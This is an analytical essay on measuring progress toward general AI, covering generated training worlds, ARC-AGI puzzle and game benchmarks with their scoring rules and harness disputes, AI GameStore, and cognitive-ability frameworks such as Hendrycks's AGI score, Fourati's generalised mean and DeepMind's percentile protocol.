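Evolution's success doesn't show that anyone has enough computing power to repeat it, and Clune himself describes the amount of computation nature used as unfathomable. Evolution also took place in the real world, where physics is consistent and objects don't disappear when an animal looks away. Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain, and he considered generating environments the hardest and least studied part of it.

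According to the SIMA Team's summary of his paper, Clune also said that the generator should be able to produce any type of environment, and that a neural network that predicts the next state of any world might do this. The SIMA Team, which includes Clune, says Genie has now achieved this goal.

If Genie 3's memory lasts about a minute, it can't reliably generate many kinds of environments, including most of those where long-term planning would be useful. For example, an animal that buries food in autumn and digs it up in winter needs a world where buried food stays buried.

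### What a learner can get from a generated world

The standard reply to Clune is that a learner can learn only what its generated worlds contain, which is true in one sense but misleading in another.

The rules of Go fit on a page, yet programs that practised against themselves have found strategies that surprised the best human players. An agent can therefore learn far more from a simple world than the world's designer knew. This is especially true when the world contains other learners, because each time one agent improves, the others face a new problem. According to Clune, good environments should provide self-play and interaction among many agents.

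The reply is right about facts that a generated world omits or misrepresents. An agent could practise on POET's courses forever without learning what a promise is. An agent trained in Genie 3's worlds might learn something false, such as that walls are more solid when it is holding a cup. More practice would reinforce the mistake, because the belief is true in those worlds.

This makes video-based generators unreliable for teaching physics for now, but that matters less for an agent like SIMA 2 than for one that starts from nothing. Gemini had already learned from a vast amount of text and images before it entered a game, so its practice worlds only had to supply experience of acting. Clune's 2019 plan relied on the environments for much more. If generated worlds contribute to AGI, the SIMA 2 approach of adding practice to an already knowledgeable model looks more plausible in the near term.

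### Is good game design a test of intelligence?

Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis argued in *General General Game AI* (2016) that research on general game AI had focused too much on playing games. People who are good with games in general can also design them and judge how others will experience them. On this view, a system with general game intelligence should be able to produce good levels for many games, including ones it hasn't seen before.

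Designing a game level seems to require something that playing it doesn't. A designer has to predict what a newcomer will notice, where they will get stuck, and when a hard jump will go from exciting to annoying. An agent can play the level perfectly without predicting any of this.

A small error is also more likely to ruin a game level than most other things AI generates. A picture of a castle is still good if one window is crooked, but if a gap in a platform game is one tile too wide to jump, nobody can finish the level, however good it looks. A generator that imitates existing levels could get 99 percent of the tiles right and still make this mistake, because one bad tile barely changes how closely the level resembles them.

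Developers can catch many such errors by having a program play the level. If the program reaches the exit, a route exists, but if it fails, the level may be impossible or the program may just play badly. Neither result shows whether a person would enjoy the level. POET's filter measures difficulty only for the walkers it is currently training, and it would accept a course that any human player would find tedious.

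World-model tests leave out game design almost entirely. Xu and colleagues measured picture quality, memory, physics and response to commands. A model could score perfectly on all four by generating an empty field with no goal and nothing to do. Genie 3 is probably best described as a generator of places, some of which might become games if someone added rules.

If an AI repeatedly designed new kinds of game that strangers chose to keep playing, that would be good evidence that it could predict human reactions in at least one field. Failure would be harder to interpret, since most people can't design a good game either, despite having general intelligence. Enjoyment is also slow and expensive to measure, and varies between players. Skill at playing an unfamiliar game is much easier to score, which helps explain why researchers have put more effort into testing AI as a player than as a designer.

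## What unfamiliar games and puzzles measure

When an AI system wins a game it has practised, the score alone doesn't show how well it learns, because it may have learned slowly over ten million games. Its learning ability is easier to judge in a game it has never seen, especially when researchers compare it with people who are also playing for the first time.

A particular game or puzzle may be absent from a model's training data even though thousands of similar ones are included. Many arguments about these tests are over how unfamiliar the games are or how much help the system should get.

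### Two definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on the report by Genewein and colleagues, proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007. It scores an agent on how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate, when nobody tells the agent which one it is in:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
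- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 3 bits and a harder one with a complexity of 10 bits. (Real programs are much longer.) Their weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. If agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the harder one, it scores 0.125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.113. If agent B has an expected reward of 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the harder one, it scores 0.0625 + 0.001 ≈ 0.064. A counts as more intelligent, even though it earns nothing in the harder environment, where B earns the maximum.

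The weights have to shrink like this because there are infinitely many environments, and the sum would otherwise have no limit. They also build in a preference for simple explanations. But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. The value of K also depends on the programming language. And a good score in simple mathematical worlds might be weak evidence of how well a system would do in the real world.

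In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition of intelligence. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), he defined it as how efficiently a system learns skills in unfamiliar situations, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

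Legg and Hutter's measure also penalises slow learners, because an agent loses reward while it is still learning. The main difference is that their measure gives full credit for knowledge that a designer built in, while Chollet's definition discounts success that relies on such knowledge.

### Games that people make for people

One way to make a broad test practical is to replace "all computable environments" with a set that people care about. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose using all the games that people could design for other people to enjoy. They argue that games are miniatures of real activities and that people use play to prepare for life, so the full range of games should require nearly every human skill. They point out that a universal measure like Legg and Hutter's would give most of its weight to games that nobody would ever build or want to play.

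Ying and colleagues' argument is more convincing for all possible games than for the ones they could test. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the computer game shop Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which of these could be written in JavaScript, scored by a computer and played within a few minutes by someone without specialist knowledge, such as the rules of poker. That left 100 games, which they acknowledge cover only casual digital games, a small part of all possible games.

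They couldn't use the originals, partly because of copyright and partly because models might have trained on them, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Automated tests checked for bugs, then a person played the game and told the model what to fix. This took about 30 minutes a game. People who compared clips of the new versions with the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games, so the copies seem faithful.

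The human players were 106 people recruited online, who each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes apiece. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused every second while the model chose its actions. The model also received a description of the game and a scratchpad for notes.

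The best model scored 8.5 percent of the human median, measured as a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. If a model scored 1 percent of the human median on 40 games and 30 percent on the other 60, its ordinary average would be 18.4 percent but its geometric mean would be about 7.7 percent. The actual results were roughly like this. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games, reached 10 to 30 percent of the human level on most of the others, and beat the median person at a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough.

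The models did worst on games that needed memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar game works, and the scratchpad did not solve the memory problem. The models could change their actions only five times a second, which may have lowered their scores in fast games but is less likely to explain their failures of planning. The results are good evidence that the models of 2025 were far behind ordinary people at picking up casual games, but they don't show how far behind the models of late 2026 are.

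### The two ARC-AGI puzzle sets

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, short red lines mark axes of symmetry and the solver must draw a diamond around each. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge of things like objects, shapes and counting.

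ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, and progress was slow until 2024, when a team reached 53.5 percent by training its model further on each puzzle during the test. Models that reason at length before answering then did much better. By February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues reported a best score above 96 percent.

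The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Less than a year after its release, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on it. The best competition entry, which had to run on limited computing power, scored 24 percent. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

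These scores may overstate how well the models handle new puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check its solutions, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether on purpose or by accident. During one test, Gemini 3 correctly called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. This shows that the model was trained on ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

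### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It uses 135 short games, which an in-house studio designed by hand, instead of static puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player has to try things, work out the rules from what changes on the screen, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that learns a game's rules by writing programs, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games private.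 It deliberately made them harder and gave them mostly different mechanics.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. So the claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

A player's score depends on how few actions it needs as well as how far it gets. For each level, let h be the number of actions taken by a typical person who completed it, and let a be the number the AI takes. The level score is (h/a)². ARC Prize caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 so that a lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels carry more weight, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

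| Level | Person's actions (h) | AI's actions (a) | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 2.5 out of 15, so the AI scores 16.7 percent despite completing four of the five levels. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. The final result is the average across all games. A low score can therefore mean that the AI gets stuck, gets through most levels clumsily, or both.

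People lose points for the same reasons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making the human level look lower, but the scoring rule makes the estimate plausible. An ordinary first-time player scores far below 100 percent.

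### The scores in 2026

The best models improved greatly in under six months. All scores in this table come from the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses for official tests of commercial models.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
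| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions during a test. The 62.7 percent score is fairer to compare with the earlier scores because ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple setup.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates how sudden the progress was. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. A model that only partly understands many games would score close to zero, and a modest improvement in understanding could raise its score a lot. So March's score of 0.50 percent was a poor guide to how much work remained.

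Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder reported that Anthropic hadn't explained Opus 5's improvement, and it considered targeted training a plausible factor. Keeping most of the games private stops a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still generate thousands of wordless grid games for practice. A model trained this way would still have to work out each new game, but it would start with more guidance on what to look for than a person who came to the testing centre unprepared.

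There is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond this kind of game. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel to a popular game, so the model could have known a good deal about how to play. A single win also doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

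### What the earlier models got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common error was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

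The models also mistook new games for old ones, so their extensive prior knowledge was a handicap. They interpreted unfamiliar screens as *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and many others, then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching key combinations as if it were *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks.

Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on the targets until it ran out of chances.

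Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick with it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't act on it. In a game built around mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then moved on to comparing the game to *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi.

This analysis depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they chose their moves. For GPT-5.5, ARC Prize had to use a special mode that prompted the model to describe its thinking, because the normal test didn't return it. Some of the indecision may also have come from the test itself. OpenAI later found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. If the same thing happened to GPT-5.5, it would help explain the indecision.

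Astra seems to have overcome the most common error. It wrote down each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves in a compact shorthand of its own. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code, and it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Earlier language models used the same method to play unfamiliar games through a planning program, but Astra had to discover the rules by playing.

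### Whose memory is it?

Astra's two scores from September differ because the software kept different information in each test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it uses compaction, summarising a long conversation instead of cutting off the oldest part. OpenAI designed both features for its own products.

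ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at full effort. It also warns against the comparison many reports made between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two models used different harnesses.

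The headline overstates this, though. In July, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Astra later scored 99.9 percent with similar help on games that ARC Prize had made harder, so memory alone can't explain its result. The simplest explanation is both that Astra is much better at these games and that the Standard harness lowers its score.

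ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the release, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a custom harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying the recorded moves of human players, so its score reflects only those players' intelligence.

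Memory features may look like a milder version of the same thing. On this view, a test of general intelligence should show what the model can do without special support, and the model should have to choose for itself what to remember. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. A common setup also makes it possible to compare companies, whereas Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals can't use.

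OpenAI replies that its models were trained to work with retained reasoning and that customers use them that way, so removing it tests a system that nobody normally uses. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratchpad, but they could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, and making them forget those thoughts after every move would be an odd way to measure their intelligence.

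It seems most reasonable to count software as part of a system's ability when it contains no knowledge of the task. A harness with a strategy for grid games contains its designer's knowledge, so the designer deserves part of the credit for its success. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games and work equally well for writing software or planning a trip, so they should count, just as memory counts as part of a person's ability. The 99.9 percent is then the better estimate of what Astra can do as people use it, and the 62.7 percent is better for comparing it with other models.

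The same question applies to AI GameStore. The models it tested had a scratchpad and a few recent screenshots, so some of their trouble with memory may have come from the setup. But adding memory alone isn't enough. A May 2026 entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where people report scores for custom harnesses, had memory and code tools but scored only 5.2 percent on the public games.

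Astra's result doesn't address the sceptics' point about continual learning either, because Astra starts each game with no memory of the others. A person who plays all 55 games will probably get better at working out new ones.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI announced Astra with a statement from Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, that it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

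OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model that created AGI. ARC Prize disagrees, and had said before the test began that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The games are small and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize notes that the real world is much more complex and open-ended.

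ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and one family of grid games covers very few of those skills. The designers aimed for games that people could finish in about 20 minutes, far less than the tens of hours in Togelius's proposal. An AI could do very well on a short game and still lose track of what it was doing in a long one.

Counting actions also measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. It leaves out computing costs and what a model learned before the game, which for Astra includes far more text than anyone could read. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Cost matters less for judging how close AI is to human ability, because the price of running a given model tends to fall quickly.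 Prior knowledge is harder to dismiss, although people also bring years of experience to a new game.

Still, Astra had to discover the rules and goals for itself, so the closed-settings argument now applies mostly to settings where the rules change, feedback comes late or people disagree about the goal.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. These will be harder to score than a grid game, because the test's designers won't know the best answer in advance.

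## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

Grid games test only a few human mental abilities. Psychologists have spent more than a century devising tests of the others, such as memory, hearing and reaction speed, and two groups of researchers have adapted this work to AI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) add up scores for ten abilities to get a single percentage. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten abilities, but propose comparing AI with people on each one separately, without giving a total.

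Both groups have to deal with AI's jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, discussed why models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in elementary mathematics. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he thought developers had to fix this "jagged intelligence" before reaching AGI, which he expected in five to eight years.

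### Ten abilities in one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If people who can repeat a long list of digits can usually repeat a long sentence too, both tests probably draw on the same ability.

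Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, split among narrower skills. Graders choose their own tasks and judge the answers themselves, so two graders could give the same model somewhat different scores. The table shows the published results for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
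| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
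| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 comes from vision (4 points) and hearing (6 points), which GPT-4 lacked. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13 points. GPT-5 still got none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts. Graders can test this by asking how Napoleon won a campaign in South Africa, where he never fought. GPT-5 was quick at reading, writing and arithmetic, but its speed score was low because it was slow at tasks that involve images, sound or a mouse pointer.

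Both models scored zero for storing memories, since their weights don't change in use. Software that saves notes could store a grocery list, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't remember a codebase can reread the whole thing each time. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

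Burnell and colleagues would instead measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, so taking notes would count as memory if it worked. This seems right for judging what a system can do at work. But the mechanism still matters for forecasting, because a method that works for a week of notes may not work for a year of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, including keeping a beat and judging melodies. Many university graduates would score below 100, so the 57 percent is not a share of what an ordinary adult can do. Burnell and colleagues also complain that earlier efforts to measure progress toward AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with real people.

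The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the project still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have probably gained some of the 3 points that GPT-5 missed for reasoning. Two of those points were for working out a rule from examples, which ARC puzzles test, and Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2. But full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total only to 60.

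### How an average hides a gap

If each ability is scored from 0 to 100, the ordinary mean of GPT-5's scores is (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30)/10 = 57. A model that scored 57 in every ability would have the same mean but, unlike GPT-5, could remember some of last week's conversation.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using the generalised mean, which can give low scores more influence:

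M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p is a number the user chooses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. When p is 0.5, the calculation takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. GPT-5's roots are 9.49, 10, 10, 8.37, 6.32, 0, 6.32, 6.32, 7.75 and 5.48. They average about 7.005, and 7.005² is about 49, which is 8 points below GPT-5's ordinary mean.

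When p is 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is zero if any score is zero.

The next table compares GPT-5 with a hypothetical model from Fourati's paper that differs only in scoring 30 for storing memories, and with a model that has equal scores for every ability.

| Value of p | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for storing memories | A model with 57 in everything |
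|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 57 | 60 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 54 | 57 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 49 | 57 |

Giving GPT-5 a modest memory raises its score by 3 points under the ordinary mean and by 54 under the geometric mean. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumptions about intelligence built into each formula.

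With the ordinary mean, a high score in one ability makes up for a low score in another. The geometric mean lets strengths offset weaknesses less fully, and it is zero if any score is zero. As p, the exponent in the generalized mean, falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, however high the others are.

Fourati prefers the stricter assumptions because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for instance, draws on working memory. But a score of zero is hard to accept for GPT-5, which could write programs and solve calculus problems. Some people with severe amnesia can still hold conversations and solve puzzles, even though they can't store new memories. How much a weakness matters depends on the task. Translating a letter takes almost no long-term memory, while managing a building project takes a lot, so no single value of p can be right for both.

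Fourati avoids choosing a single value of p by averaging the results for all values from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. The calculation replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number, which is why Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have given 8. GPT-5's overall score is much less sensitive to the replacement, and would be about 22 with true zeros.

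Fourati also points out that the score of 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version scored about 18 percent. This is weak support, because the two scales measure different things in different units. The two scores may also not be close for newer models. A model with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero for storing memories would get less than 40 on Fourati's measure, so unless Opus 5 can store memories much better than GPT-5 could, it would score far below the 90 percent it got on ARC-AGI-2.

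Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the same problem. A model could score 90 in total but zero on storing memories, and they say it would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues, who published their protocol in March 2026, leave out the total altogether. Eight of their ten faculties are basic ones: perception, producing outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The protocol has three steps:

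1. **Test the system.** Researchers give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. The tasks stay private so that developers can't train models on them, and an independent group checks both the tasks and the results.
2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has at least the equivalent of a high-school education.
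3. **Compare them.** For each faculty, researchers work out what percentage of the people the system beats.

If a system did better than 300 out of 1,000 people on the attention tasks, it would be at the 30th percentile for attention, no matter how good it was at mathematics. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people can do. If it were above the median in all ten faculties, it would do at least as well as half the sample in each.

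Percentiles have a clearer meaning than Hendrycks and colleagues' points, and researchers don't have to decide how much hearing is worth compared with reasoning. But the averaging problem returns within each faculty. Memory, for example, includes recalling facts and past events, retaining skills, and remembering to do something later. Researchers would have to decide how to combine these before placing a system at the 30th percentile for memory.

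Tools also make scoring difficult. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools, because that is how people use it. But if the system can look up historical events online, a history quiz measures its ability to search much more than its memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still mostly measures search.

In March the protocol was still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues had drawn profiles only of imaginary systems. They judged that good tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These include the abilities that sceptics most often say AI lacks, so the missing tests could have done the most to settle the argument. Google DeepMind ran a public contest with $200,000 in prizes to get such tests. The announcement by Burnell and colleagues still showed no results for a real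 system in November 2026, and no official profile seems to have appeared elsewhere.

zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes one of the tests the contest produced, Turn Bench, which won a prize for testing executive functions. In one set of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the farm. In one game, a version of Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that building the farm had been a critical mistake, then "I must finish what I started," and kept building.

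The other games are battles between creatures whose strengths the player has to discover, and in some of them the strengths reverse midway. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, found a good match on its third turn but wasted turns testing its other creatures again. By the time it committed, around turn 13, the strengths had reversed, and it didn't adapt.

All five people who tried the battles found them trivial. Five testers are far from the representative sample the protocol calls for, so their results can't be used to calculate percentiles. zxsimon also doubts we can assume that success in such games carries over to useful work. Decades of research link people's test scores to their job performance, but little comparable research exists on language models.

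This is a problem for both frameworks. A short test can indicate a broad ability in people because human abilities tend to rise and fall together. Someone who is excellent at calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so a good result on one test is a much less reliable sign of an AI's other abilities than of a person's.

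An average can also hide occasional failures on the same task. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a separate test, released on 24 November 2026, that uses 544 prompts to check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. Even with a small error rate, failures accumulate over many attempts, as they do when a robot performs long chores.

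### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Some researchers think AI shouldn't aim for the human profile of abilities at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues that people are not general in any meaningful way, so matching them can't be what makes an AI general.

They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people overlook most of what they can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Computer programs play much better than he does, and writing such a program is no longer especially hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because people in general are bad at it.

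Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can learn useful skills they lack. The main measure would be how quickly it learns something new. They expect specialised systems to do best, since a system that spreads limited resources over every task will be worse at each one.

If they are right, there is no single distance to measure. One system might learn chemistry faster than any chemist but take a thousand times as long as a child to learn to tie shoelaces. Averaging the two results would not describe its ability in either task.

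Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here, but it matters less than they suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues need only a list of things that educated people can do, and the list is just as useful if "general" is the wrong word for it. The case for specialisation is also weaker than it looks, because it relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem, but it gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, whereas real problems have a lot in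 common. A model that learns to program can use that skill in mathematics and in unfamiliar games, as Astra did.

Their alternative would be hard to measure too. They fault OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but "anything important" is also an ever-growing set, and people disagree about what belongs in it. It is easy to measure how fast a system learns one new task, but much harder to measure this for all the important ones.

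### Which gap blocks which task

A profile of scores can be useful even if no total score is. A hospital that wants an AI to summarise written records can ignore a low score for musical judgement, but it should care a lot about made-up facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) goes through GPT-5's gaps in this way. Khoja also helped write the definition. The tasks in the third column are illustrations.

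| Gap | Evidence from 2025 | Task it would hinder | Khoja and Hiscott's view of what would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing memories | GPT-5 scored zero | Learning how an office works over several months | A breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models |
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial test, people 88.9% | Working from a technical drawing | Ordinary engineering |
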